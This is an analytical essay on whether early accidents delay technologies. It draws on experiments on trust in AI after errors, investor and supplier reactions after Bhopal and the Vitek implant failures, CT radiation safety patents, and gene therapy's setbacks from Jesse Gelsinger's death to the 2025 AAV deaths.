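Most of the studies of how blame spreads measured opinions minutes after people read a short story. Surveys of fear after self-driving car crashes also measure opinions, rather than whether people use the cars. Distrust can set a technology's adoption back by years only if it lasts and changes what people do.

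There is fairly good evidence that beliefs affect behaviour over short periods. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was set to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer. They used the AI more when they believed it was more accurate. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment that gave 577 people an incentive to choose well. People who saw more errors used the AI less, and errors on easy tasks did not reduce use more than errors on hard ones.

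Distrust also carried over from task to task. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, people who ended one task believing the AI was 10 points less accurate began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points lower. The researchers consider a complete reset the rational response, but that seems too strict, because poor work on one task is some evidence about the same system's work on another. If the same fraction carried over again, only one or two of the 10 points would remain after a second change of task. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied unrelated algorithms, which is closer to the case of a whole technology. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, one algorithm's bad performance made people less willing to use the others.

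Biswas and colleagues also found that participants revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single error destroys trust, at least when people see a series of ordinary results instead of one dramatic accident. But people who revise their beliefs slowly will also regain trust slowly once the product improves.

None of this research measures an effect that lasts for months or years. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which people gave the most weight to the most recent result. A run of good results might therefore soon outweigh an early failure, but only for people who keep using the technology.

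Longoni and colleagues came closest to studying adoption. In three studies, some people read about an algorithm's failure and were asked about applying for a public service that used an algorithm. Others read about a human's failure and were asked about a service run by humans. The first group was less willing to apply, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. However, the expectation that the next algorithm would fail explained only 25% to 30% of this difference. Some of the rest may reflect a reluctance to let software make such decisions at all, which would have existed without any failure. In the study of disability benefits, the average participant still leaned towards applying after reading about the algorithm's errors, so people who need the money may put up with a system they distrust.

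Citizens also usually can't choose whether a person or an algorithm will assess their claim, as Longoni and colleagues note. The agency decides, and its officials may care more about cost or legal risk than about what the public thinks of algorithms. According to the same paper, the press reported more than 370 incidents linked to AI and algorithms in about three years. AI use has grown a great deal since then.

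## How investors, regulators and inventors respond to an accident

An accident can slow a technology long after the public has forgotten, because relatively few people decide whether to finance, approve, insure and supply that technology. An accident can also speed up research, because inventors learn what to fix and customers become willing to pay for the repair.

### How an accident slows a field

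After an accident, modest reactions from several groups can together stop a project that no single reaction would have stopped. Suppose a company can spend $100 million now on a product that will bring in $200 million in six years. Investors who require a return of 10% a year value that income at 200/1.1^6, or $113 million, so they fund the project. After another firm's accident, they may think the field is riskier and require 12%. The income is then worth $101 million today, still just enough to fund the project. If investors stay at 10% but regulators take a year longer to review the product, it is worth $103 million. If both happen, the value falls to 200/1.12^7, or $90 million, and the company drops the project.

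Regulators can halt trials, as they did with the antibodies against NGF, or suspend permits, as California later did with driverless taxis run by Cruise. They can also ban a whole category, as the FDA did in 1992 when it banned the cosmetic use of silicone breast implants for 14 years because of health concerns about leaking silicone. The economists Galasso and Luo (2023) point out in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* that firms may put off new products until they know what the rules will be.

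Insurers and suppliers can stop a product that regulators still allow. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Insurers then became reluctant to cover anything to do with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public, according to a 1985 report quoted in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008). A supplier that earns very little from a field has even less reason to stay in it.

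Researchers tend to move to other subjects when grants become scarce or listed companies withdraw, as they did from gene therapy. Bringing researchers back can take longer than restoring a budget, because by then they have built careers in other fields.

A supplier's sales policy or a regulator's list of required tests stays in force until somebody changes it, whether or not the public remembers the accident.

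### Chemical shares after Bhopal

Barnett and King mainly studied how much one chemical firm's accident hurts other chemical firms. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. For 735 firms with chemical operations, they measured how far share prices departed from their expected values in the five days after each accident at another firm.

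Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, the drop was about 1.1%, not much less than the 1.4% that the firm responsible for an average accident lost over the whole period. After 1989, the effect on other firms was negligible.

The change in 1989 coincided with Responsible Care, a programme in which chemical firms opened their plants to visitors, advertised and kept local officials informed. Barnett and King found that the programme reduced the damage that an accident at a member firm did to other firms, which suggests that investors were not simply forgetting Bhopal. Earlier research had found no sign that members cut pollution faster than other firms. The programme may therefore have reassured people without making the plants much safer.

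Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995) found in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* that other chemical producers' shares fell slightly after Bhopal and later recovered the whole loss. For several years, however, investors reacted more strongly to each new accident. A 1% fall in share prices is too small to delay a technology by years, and neither study measured whether firms cut their research.

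### Rivals and inventors

An accident can also lead customers to switch to rival firms, but the evidence on whether those firms then innovate more is mixed. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes one study in which rivals innovated more after medical device recalls, and another in which rivals innovated less after drug withdrawals. Perhaps a device recall more often exposes a defect in one model, while a drug's failure casts doubt on every drug that works the same way.

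The best evidence that inventors respond to an accident comes from computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. A CT scan uses far more radiation than an ordinary X-ray. In October 2009 the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had set up a scanner wrongly and given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans. The New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, but concluded that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules.

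In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients believed that a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 25% in a different survey in 2010.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, tested whether this fear changed what people invented. They used difference-in-differences to compare US patents on X-ray and CT equipment from 2005 to 2015 in eight subclasses related to safety, such as shielding and dose control, with those in a control group of 132 subclasses for other features. From 2010 onwards, each safety subclass gained an average of 1.78 patents a year relative to the control group, an increase of roughly 110% over the about 1.63 it would otherwise have had.

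The percentage increase is large, but it is from a small base and amounts to about 14 extra patents a year, in a field that produced roughly 400. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 200%.

The control group may have changed too. If firms moved engineers from image quality to safety, patents on image quality would fall and the increase in safety patents would look larger than it was. Galasso and Luo therefore tried control groups outside radiation equipment and estimated increases of 56% to 87%. When they left out every firm that patented in both groups, the estimate fell to 36% (p = 0.07). Safety research very probably increased, but it may not have doubled.

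The number of new products also increased. FDA clearances for diagnostic devices that emit radiation rose by about 30% relative to those for other devices (p = 0.07), and most of the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned "dose". The new demand for safety outweighed the effect of slower FDA reviews. From the last quarter of 2009, the agency took much longer to approve radiation-emitting diagnostic devices, relative to others, according to Galasso and Luo's *Online Appendices* (2020).

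Manufacturers added simple features, such as a display of the radiation dose and an alert when it passes a set level, which help prevent mistakes like the one at Cedars-Sinai. The industry association soon wrote these features into its standards. Manufacturers also promoted a much more radical change, iterative reconstruction, in which a computer starts with a guess at the image and repeatedly improves it. This can reduce the dose by up to 90%.

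Engineers had known about iterative reconstruction since the 1970s, but it then took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even with modern computers it was slower, and the images looked so unnaturally smooth that radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Before the accidents, most customers cared more about sharper images than about the dose.

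GE and Siemens included the method in new products in 2010, so they had probably started work on it before the accidents. The scare seems to have brought an old idea into use sooner, rather than inspiring a new one. Faster computers might eventually have brought it into use anyway.

The 2019 version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* reports that safety patents rose by 280% at the five largest firms and 110% at the others, but the later published version concludes that the two groups responded similarly in patents. The large firms did respond more strongly in new products and in iterative reconstruction, so a safety scare may strengthen the companies that already dominate a market.

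Doctors used CT scanners less while inventors were improving them. Among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, the number of high-radiation scans fell by about 20% relative to other scans and had not recovered by 2017. Hospitals also became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner, relative to a chest X-ray machine.

The large drop in scans began only in 2012, so something else may have contributed. But Galasso and Luo found no matching cut in what Medicare paid for these scans, and the drop was steeper in California and Alabama, where the six hospitals were. Other rich countries saw no comparable decline. Some of the missing scans may have been unnecessary, and patients were better off without any that were.

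CT was already well established in 2009. Americans had more than 62 million scans in 2006 alone, and the overdoses came from the scanner settings hospitals used rather than from a poorly understood machine. The study is therefore good evidence of how inventors respond to fear, but weaker evidence about the effects of early failures.

### The failed jaw implants

Jaw implants are a closer example of an early failure. Vitek was the leading American maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. The FDA approved its product in 1983, and surgeons liked it, but several years later surgeons found that implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

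Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's plastic, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of any permanent implant, not only jaw joints. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, during a wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued.

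Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on implants that had not failed. They compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. They counted a patent subclass as an implant subclass if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. From 1990 onwards, implant subclasses averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 predicted from the comparison, a drop of 36%. In their preferred estimate, applications to the FDA for high-risk implants fell by about half.

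A lack of materials explains this drop better than fear among patients. Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in operations involving implants, relative to other procedures, and the FDA did not take longer to review implants. American firms cut back much more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Some American firms may have switched to other devices, but such switching could account for at most 17% of the estimated effect.

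DuPont's own research did not suffer, because implants were such a small part of its market that it had as much reason as before to develop new plastics. Innovation declined instead at companies making heart valves and other implants that had nothing to do with Vitek, even though it was DuPont that paid for the lawsuits.

In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of raw materials from most of these lawsuits. Four or five years later, and more than a decade after Vitek's bankruptcy, implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to other devices. The law may not fully explain the recovery, because implant makers had also been finding other materials and offering suppliers better protection. Patenting did not rise above its old level to make up for the lost years, so some of the missing inventions may never have been made.

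### When an accident redirects research

Doctors used CT scanners less, even as inventors improved them. Patients kept receiving implants, although inventors produced fewer new ones. In both cases, public fear alone would have been a poor predictor of research.

The two patent results are not directly comparable. The 36% drop is in implant patents of every kind, while the 110% increase is in safety patents relative to other patents on the same radiation machines. That increase could occur even if total research on the machines fell, though such a fall is unlikely because FDA clearances for radiation equipment rose.

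Galasso and Luo explain the CT result with a simple model. A hospital values a scanner at b − rH, where b is its quality, r is its riskiness and H is how much the hospital expects harm from radiation to cost. An accident raises H. In this invented example, it doubles from 0.2 to 0.4:

| Scanner | Quality (b) | Risk (r) | Value before the accident | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
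| Safer but blurrier design | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Sharper but riskier design | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The accident changes which new design the hospital values more than the existing product, from the sharper one to the safer one, so the manufacturer drops the first project and starts the second. Total research is likely to rise if the product can be made much safer. In the model, where every combination of quality and risk is equally likely, research rises whenever the existing product is in the riskier half of the range. If the product is already fairly safe, research can fall.

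In the model, a firm can build the safer design. Implant makers could not be sure of this, because even a company with a safer heart valve needed a supplier willing to sell it the plastic. Offering a higher price might not have helped, since a lawsuit could cost the supplier far more than the material was worth. A small manufacturer could promise to cover the supplier's legal costs, but the promise would be worthless if the manufacturer went bankrupt.

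An accident is therefore most likely to redirect research when engineers know how to reduce the risk and customers will pay for the safer product. It is most likely to reduce research when a company or agency that the whole field depends on withdraws, especially if that organization has little to gain from staying.

Most lawsuits over medical devices do much less damage to the wider field than those against DuPont did. Galasso and Luo studied 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and found that sued firms were about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product of the kind involved in the lawsuits. The drop lasted as long as the litigation, about seven years on average. Rivals selling the same kind of device cut back by less, and the effect did not reach other kinds of device, even closely related ones. The number of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended, and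 devices introduced during or after it were safer. Smaller firms may do worse because they are less able to survive seven years of lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo suggest that liability could also drive away suppliers in AI and robotics, because start-ups play a large part in both fields. A start-up that builds medical software on another company's AI model would be in the same position as the heart valve makers if the model's owner decided medical customers were not worth the legal risk.

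## Gene therapy before and after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jennifer Doudna remembers gene therapy mostly going away for at least a decade after Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. But researchers kept starting about 100 trials a year. The field stopped growing, and companies cut back their research while public laboratories did more. It is hard to tell how much of this his death caused, because children in another trial developed leukaemia three years later, technology shares crashed in between, and few of the treatments worked.

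### The Pennsylvania trial

Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day. Babies with the disorder usually fall into a coma soon after birth, and half of them die within a month. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to treat babies with the disorder. They altered an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, to make it harmless, then added a working copy of the faulty gene. Gelsinger volunteered for a safety study that offered no benefit to his health.

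Gelsinger was the 18th person to receive the virus, which doctors infused into the artery that supplies the liver. Earlier volunteers had suffered flu-like symptoms. Gelsinger had a violent immune reaction, his kidneys, liver and lungs failed, and he died four days later, on 17 September. The team later concluded that he had probably been exposed to the same virus before, and that his antibodies had intensified the reaction instead of stopping it.

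According to Distillations, two earlier patients had suffered serious side effects. The rules required the team to tell the FDA immediately and pause the trial, but it did neither. High doses of adenovirus had also killed two monkeys, and the review *CRISPR Gene Therapy* describes their liver damage as similar to Gelsinger's. The researchers had not told Gelsinger about the patients or the monkeys. Tests before his infusion showed that his liver was working poorly, so arguably he should not have received it. James Wilson, who led the trial, had a stake in the company that owned the technology, though he denied that money had affected the study.

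More than 400 people came to a public meeting in December 1999 to hear the first findings. Wilson told them that human error by his team had not caused the death (*Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1999). The university later paid the US government $517,496 to settle allegations of false statements, and a partner hospital paid $514,622 (*U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death*, Penn Almanac). The parties did not admit the allegations (*Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*, The Pennsylvania Gazette).

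These lapses make the death an awkward example of an early failure, because the team knew that adenovirus could be dangerous, even though nobody yet understood why. Some of the reaction was also to one institution's conduct, and regulators could punish broken rules at Pennsylvania without concluding anything about gene therapy elsewhere. But when the FDA stopped the trial in January 2000, several other trials also stopped, according to *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004).

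### Leukaemia after a cure

Later in 2000, French doctors reported that they had treated children with SCID-X1, an inherited disorder that leaves a child with almost no working immune system. The treatment was the field's first clear success. The doctors took bone marrow cells from each child, used a retrovirus to add a working gene, and put the cells back.

A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's own DNA. This is useful in blood stem cells, which divide throughout life, because every new cell inherits the added genes. But the doctors could not control where the virus inserted them. In some cells it inserted them next to LMO2, a gene that can cause cancer, and switched it on. Those cells then multiplied out of control.

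By the end of 2002, two of the ten French children had developed a disease resembling leukaemia. *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine* reports that 5 of 20 patients with SCID-X1 eventually developed it, and one of the five died. A sixth child developed leukaemia 15 years later, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*.

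Regulators temporarily stopped several trials in 2002. In January 2003, after learning of the second French case, the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that the agency eased the ban that April. The FDA's halt was short and covered only treatments that might share the fault.

The two disasters had different causes. Gelsinger died within days from his body's reaction to the adenovirus itself. The retrovirus caused cancer over years because of where it inserted the gene. An observer who judged each vector separately would have learned nothing about the danger of one from the failure of the other.

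However, most trials used one of those two vectors. Of the 918 trials that Edelstein and colleagues had found by January 2004, 28% used retroviruses and 26% used adenoviruses. A gene therapy chosen at random in 2003 was therefore more likely than not to use a vector with a known serious fault. Blame spread to all gene therapies, but it was partly justified for a large share of them.

### Clinical trials stopped growing

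Edelstein and colleagues counted 37 new trials worldwide in 1993 and 64 in 1998, with rises and falls in between. The next table shows what happened afterwards. Its last column extends a straight line fitted to the 1993–1998 figures.

| Year | New trials | Earlier trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 113 | 80 |
| 2000 | 94 | 88 |
| 2001 | 96 | 95 |
| 2002 | 76 | 102 |
| 2003 | 53 | 109 |

In 2000 and 2001, researchers started about as many trials as expected from the earlier trend, and the number fell clearly below it only in 2002. The number of new trials more than halved in the four years after the 1999 peak, but that peak was exceptionally high.

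Gelsinger's death may still have set gene therapy back. Trials take a long time to plan, so many of those that began in 2000 were probably in preparation before he died, and any effect may have appeared later. But by 2002 the French children were falling ill and investors had lost a great deal of money on technology shares, so we can't use the trial count to separate the effect of his death from the effects of these events.

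The figure for 2003 is also doubtful. Edelstein and colleagues compiled it in January 2004, when their database may not yet have included all the latest trials. The yearly figures add up to only 790 of the 918 trials, and some of the missing 128 may belong in the years of the apparent decline.

Later counts show a plateau. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) used an updated version of the same database and found 117 new trials in 1999, 120 in 2008 and 163 in 2015. The database grew by 1,417 trials between January 2004 and the end of 2015, and 521 of those date from 2012 to 2015. That leaves about 112 a year for 2004 to 2011, or slightly fewer if some of the added trials were from before 2004.

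The Rett Syndrome Research Trust's *3900 Trials and Counting* (2025), a charity's summary of a later review, likewise puts the number of new trials at about 100 a year from 1999 to 2012, then rising to a peak of 246 in 2020. The totals fit this account. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2017* (Ginn, Amaya and colleagues) counted almost 2,600 trials by November 2017, and *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (Ginn, Mandwie and colleagues, 2024) counted 3,900 by March 2023, an increase of about 240 a year.

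So *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery* is wrong to say that the harm to patients "basically brought the development of gene-therapy-based therapeutics to a halt". Hanna and colleagues make the milder claim that reports of harm caused the dips in the number of trials. But they don't compare gene therapy with any other field, and the dip after 2008 also coincided with a worldwide financial crisis.

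The length of the delay depends on how the field would have grown without the plateau. From 1993 to 1999, the number of new trials grew by about 20% a year. At that rate, it would have reached 246 in 2003 instead of 2020, which implies a delay of about 17 years. On the straight line in the table, it would have reached 246 only in 2022, two years later than it did. But nobody could have kept up growth of 20% a year, which would have meant about 5,200 new trials in 2020 alone. Some kind of plateau was therefore coming, though perhaps later and at a higher level.

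The recovery after 2012 also came partly from a new kind of treatment, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, add a gene that makes them attack a cancer, and return them to the body. *Global Perspective on the Development of Genetically Modified Immune Cells* counts 8 such trials registered from 2003 to 2007, 72 from 2008 to 2012 and 608 in the most recent five-year period it covers. These trials count as gene therapy, but they do little for children with inherited diseases. Single-gene disorders accounted for about a tenth of all gene therapy trials in both 2004 and 2015. Patients with those disorders may have waited longer than the total number of trials suggests.

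### Companies left and public laboratories stayed

Patents offer a better test, because gene therapy can be compared with another technology. In *Progress and setbacks*, the management scholars Kapoor and Klueter (2020) compare it with monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies manufactured to attack one chosen target. Both technologies attracted great excitement in the late 1980s and then ran into serious trouble, about ten years apart.

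To find when each technology ran into trouble, Kapoor and Klueter collected more than 7,000 articles from newspapers and scientific journals and divided the number of negative words in each by the number of positive ones. Coverage of antibodies turned sharply negative from 1989 to 1992, and coverage of gene therapy from 1999 to 2002. They then used about 20,000 patent records for each technology to compare each organisation's patenting in the three years after the trouble with its patenting in the five years before it.

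The next table shows the results for gene therapy, where a value of 1 means no change. The figures for particular groups are calculated from the coefficients that Kapoor and Klueter published.

| Organisations | Gene therapy patenting in 2003–05 relative to 1998–2002 |
|---|---|
| All | 0.89 |
| Public research bodies | 1.15 |
| Established drug companies | 0.77 |
| Biotechnology companies | 0.71 |
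| Firms listed on a stock market | 0.70 |
| Privately financed firms | 0.94 |

Gene therapy patenting fell by only 11% overall, although the field was said to have disappeared. The fall was larger among listed firms, at about 30%. Merck and Pfizer, for example, sharply reduced or sold their gene therapy units. Patenting at public research bodies showed a statistically significant increase, while the change at privately financed firms was not significant.

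That increase suggests that scientists avoided the name "gene therapy", as Doudna remembers, more than they avoided the work itself. Kapoor and Klueter could find much of the work done under other names because they selected patents by a specialist database's classification rather than by title.

The change in patenting also varied by country. In countries where investors could easily move their money, such as the United States, Britain and Switzerland, patenting fell to about 75% of its earlier level. Where moving money was harder, as in France, Japan and China, it rose slightly, to about 110%. Scientists everywhere had the same news about the vectors, so the technical problems alone can't easily explain this difference. Investors seem to have withdrawn their money where they could do so quickly.

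But investors may have left gene therapy partly because of the stock market crash. Kapoor and Klueter consider the crash an unlikely main cause, because patenting on antibodies did not fall. This comparison supports their view less than it seems to, because by 2002 companies were selling antibodies successfully, while gene therapy had no products on the American or European market. In a crash, investors may well abandon the riskier of two technologies even without a patient's death.

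Antibody patenting rose by about 12% between the same two periods, though the increase is not statistically significant. Gene therapy patenting therefore fell by about 20% relative to antibodies. This rough difference-in-differences estimate is too high if drug companies moved researchers from gene therapy to antibodies, and too low if firms had already cut back by 2002, because three of the five earlier years belong to the troubled period.

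It also covers everything that went wrong from 1999 to 2002. Kapoor and Klueter did not try to separate the effect of Gelsinger's death from that of the leukaemia cases, and they could hardly have done so with their data.

A 20% shortfall over three years equals about 0.6 years of work at the earlier pace. Over ten years, it would have equaled two. This assumes that every patent is equally useful, which is generous. The missing patents were at companies, which usually pay for the large trials that bring a treatment to market, so commercial development could have lost more than research did. Still, a lost decade would require far more damage than the patents show.

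### Antibodies failed too

Antibody patenting fell to 0.76 of its previous level after its own bad years, compared with 0.89 for gene therapy. The difference could be due to chance, but antibody patenting clearly did no better.

Yet the main problem with antibodies was that they did too little for patients, which is why 15 of the 16 most important candidates failed in trials around 1990. One product, the sepsis treatment Centoxin, did cause alarm about safety. It went on sale in Europe in 1991, and its maker withdrew it at the end of 1992 after unexpectedly many patients in certain groups died. Companies cut antibody research at least as much as they later cut gene therapy research, even though people remembered no single victim by name.

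Antibodies recovered much faster because a good product soon appeared. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved the antibody ReoPro in 1994, and scientists learned to make antibodies that the human immune system was less likely to reject. Within two decades, five of the ten best-selling drugs in the world were antibodies. Gene therapy had no comparable success to bring companies back. Europe did not approve its first gene therapy until 2012, and it treated an extremely rare disease.

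In 2006 an antibody trial went wrong as dramatically as Gelsinger's had. Six people suffered multiple organ failure immediately after receiving an antibody from a start-up called TeGenero. Press coverage of antibodies became extremely negative that year, then returned to its earlier tone the next. Critics blamed inadequate testing before the trial, and Kapoor and Klueter conclude that the problem was with one firm, not with antibodies in general.

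They base this on press coverage and the technology's later history, and they did not separately estimate what happened to patents after 2006. Research might have grown even faster without the disaster, but nobody seriously argues that it set antibodies back a decade. By 2006 doctors had years of experience with antibodies that worked, experience they almost entirely lacked with gene therapy in 1999, so one failure gave them much less reason to suspect the rest.

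### Whether gene therapy was ready

The main rival explanation is that gene therapy stalled because its vectors were immature. Each vector is almost a separate technology with its own problems, and researchers had only begun to solve them when investors put money in. Companies then had to show results before their vectors could produce them. On this account, they would have run out of money and given up even if no patient had died.

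Wilson has come to agree with much of this. In a 2009 article he criticised the "hyperaccelerated transition to the clinic" of the 1990s, according to Distillations. He blamed simple models suggesting that gene therapy ought to work, charities desperate for cures, overenthusiastic scientists, uncritical journalists, and investors who paid for treatments without good evidence. He has an obvious interest in spreading responsibility for what happened in his own trial, but others had made the same complaint before 2009. The Washington Post, in its first report of Gelsinger's death, called it "the latest in a series of setbacks" for an approach that had not yet cured anyone.

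The trials support him. By January 2004, after more than 14 years of testing in people, only 24 of the 918 trials had reached the late stages that normally come just before approval. Edelstein and colleagues found lasting, meaningful benefits in only one group of diseases, the severe immune deficiencies. About a third of the trials for single-gene disorders were for cystic fibrosis, and those had given patients no lasting benefit. If the deaths had been the main obstacle, we would expect companies to have abandoned promising treatments shortly before approval, but very few treatments had got that far.

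In 2004, within five years of Gelsinger's death, a gene therapy for head and neck cancer went on the market in China. It uses an adenovirus, the same kind of vector that killed him, and more than 10,000 patients have received it without obvious serious side effects. But researchers have questioned how well it works, and its approval did not start a wave of other successful gene therapies, which suggests that permission to sell was not enough.

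Still, immature vectors don't explain the whole delay. If the vectors needed more research, companies slowed that research by withdrawing. Reports of harm were also one of the main ways investors learned that the vectors were immature. Gelsinger's death was a scandal, but it was also evidence of a technical problem, and investors who left because of it may have been right about how far away the products were.

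Without the deaths, commercial enthusiasm would most plausibly still have faded in the early 2000s, because of the crash and the lack of results, but it would have faded less. The FDA approved its first treatment with an adeno-associated virus (AAV), for an inherited form of blindness, in 2017. That approval might have come one to three years sooner without the deaths. This range is a judgement rather than a measurement. The low end is close to the patent calculation, and the high end allows for the companies that left and the years some of them took to return.

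### Whether the deaths produced safer vectors

The estimate would be lower if the deaths also sped up the search for better vectors. The best evidence for this is Wilson's change of direction. After the trial he considered leaving science, then decided to find out why Gelsinger's immune system had reacted so badly. He concluded that altering adenovirus might never make it safe enough, and turned to AAV, which provokes little or no immune response at low doses. His laboratory tested hundreds of AAV variants and found that some are best at reaching the heart, others the liver or the brain. Companies used that work to develop later treatments.

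The number of trials shows a wider but incomplete shift. Only 19 trials (2%) had used AAV by January 2004, compared with about 136 (nearly 10%) of the 1,417 trials added to the database over the next 12 years. The share using retroviruses fell from 28% to about 13%. The share using adenoviruses fell only from 26% to about 20%, and researchers used them in more trials after 2004 than before. Many of the later ones were probably cancer trials, where patients have more to gain and an immune reaction may even help.

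AAV was already in use when Gelsinger died, and its advantages were known, so some of the switch to it would have happened anyway. But his death gave the leader of one of the best laboratories a strong reason to switch early. Although his death delayed gene therapy for others, patients with spinal muscular atrophy, whose treatment uses AAV, quite possibly got it sooner as a result.

AAV was safer, but its safety depended on the dose. In 2018 Wilson warned that high doses had damaged the nerves and livers of animals. Doctors can often use a small dose for the eye, but to reach muscles throughout the body they have to put enormous numbers of viruses into the blood, and the next deaths occurred among patients treated this way.

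### The deaths of 2025

Several patients died in 2025 after receiving AAV gene therapy. Gene therapy was much more established by then, so their deaths are a second test of whether visible harm stops the field.

Some of those who died had received Elevidys, a treatment made by the American company Sarepta for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles. The FDA then allowed a new study of whether giving patients immune-suppressing drugs before and after the infusion reduces the risk of acute liver damage. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports this in *又一例基因治疗患儿死亡背后* (2026), which also explains why a safe dose is hard to find. Patients develop antibodies to AAV after one treatment, so doctors can't start with a small dose and increase it, and a patient whose first dose is too low to work can't have a second.

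Another boy with Duchenne died in August 2025 in a Chinese trial of a gene-editing treatment from HuidaGene Therapeutics. The company attributed his death to lung failure during a severe immune reaction (*Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial*, The Straits Times, 2026). He was the last of four boys to join the trial and received the high dose. The other three did not have the same reaction. The public learned of his death only a year later, when the medical news outlet STAT reported it.

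In March 2025 a six-year-old girl with a disorder of brain development died in Shanghai, days after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment. In July 2026 an investigation by Science and Retraction Watch revealed her death, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). The researchers had published a paper in Nature that February that did not mention her death.

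The Shanghai case resembles Gelsinger's. The team had a warning from monkey tests and did not tell the family, according to 虎嗅网's *FDA放行、猴实验过关，3岁发育迟缓女童基因治疗65小时后离世* (2026). On 13 November 2026 the Shanghai authorities announced that the lead scientist and the paper's first author had lost their jobs. Both are barred from publicly funded research projects and awards for five years.

Secrecy prevented any public backlash for more than a year, but it kept other doctors from learning about the danger. The girl died five months before the boy in the HuidaGene trial. Both had a severe immune reaction after a high dose of AAV, although doctors put the virus into her spinal fluid and his bloodstream. We can't know whether news of her death would have prevented his, but it would have given his doctors and parents a reason to ask about the dose.

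### One fault in two treatments

The clearest example of a shared fault comes from the American company Capsida Biotherapeutics. In September 2025 a girl under four became the first person to receive its treatment for a rare brain disorder. Capsida had altered the outer shell of an AAV so that it would attach to the lining of the brain's blood vessels and pass into the brain. The girl died about 65 hours after the infusion, when her brain swelled.

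The New England Journal of Medicine published the findings on 2 December 2026, and 虎嗅网's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026) summarises them. The virus had collected in the lining of blood vessels in the girl's brain and lungs, and the worst damage was in very small veins. The altered shell may have been responsible, but the investigators don't know exactly what triggered the damage.

Capsida had tested the treatment on monkeys at about twice the girl's dose and found nothing wrong when it examined them months later. After her death, researchers repeated the experiment with a higher dose and different preventive drugs, and examined the monkeys' brains after three days. They found swelling, and one monkey died. Because the dose, the drugs and the timing of the examination all changed, it remains unclear which of them explains the different results.

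Capsida closed the trial. It also closed a Parkinson's disease trial that had not yet treated anyone, because that treatment used the same shell. One product's failure stopped another for a good reason, independent of public opinion. Companies like to reuse a vector because it saves years of work, but the vector's faults carry over to each new product.

By contrast, two treatments can share a label and still differ greatly. At about the time the Shanghai girl died, American doctors treated a baby known as KJ, who had a life-threatening liver disorder. Both children received base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, and each treatment was designed for that one child. But KJ's treatment was delivered to the liver in tiny fat particles, while the girl's was delivered to the brain by a virus. KJ had no serious side effects in the early follow-up and could tolerate more protein in his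 diet, according to 虎嗅网's *自闭症基因治疗，距离真正能用还有多远？* (2026). A ban on "gene editing" after the Shanghai death would have covered both treatments, although the danger probably came from the virus.

### Whether the field stalled again

Regulators allowed work on gene therapy to continue after the deaths of 2025. By mid-2026 the FDA had approved Regeneron's gene therapy for hearing loss and had set out a way to test treatments made for individual patients, according to BioPharma Dive's series *Gene Therapy*. Another company, uniQure, planned to apply for approval after the agency became more favourable. Intellia's gene-editing drug for a rare swelling disorder succeeded in a late-stage trial.

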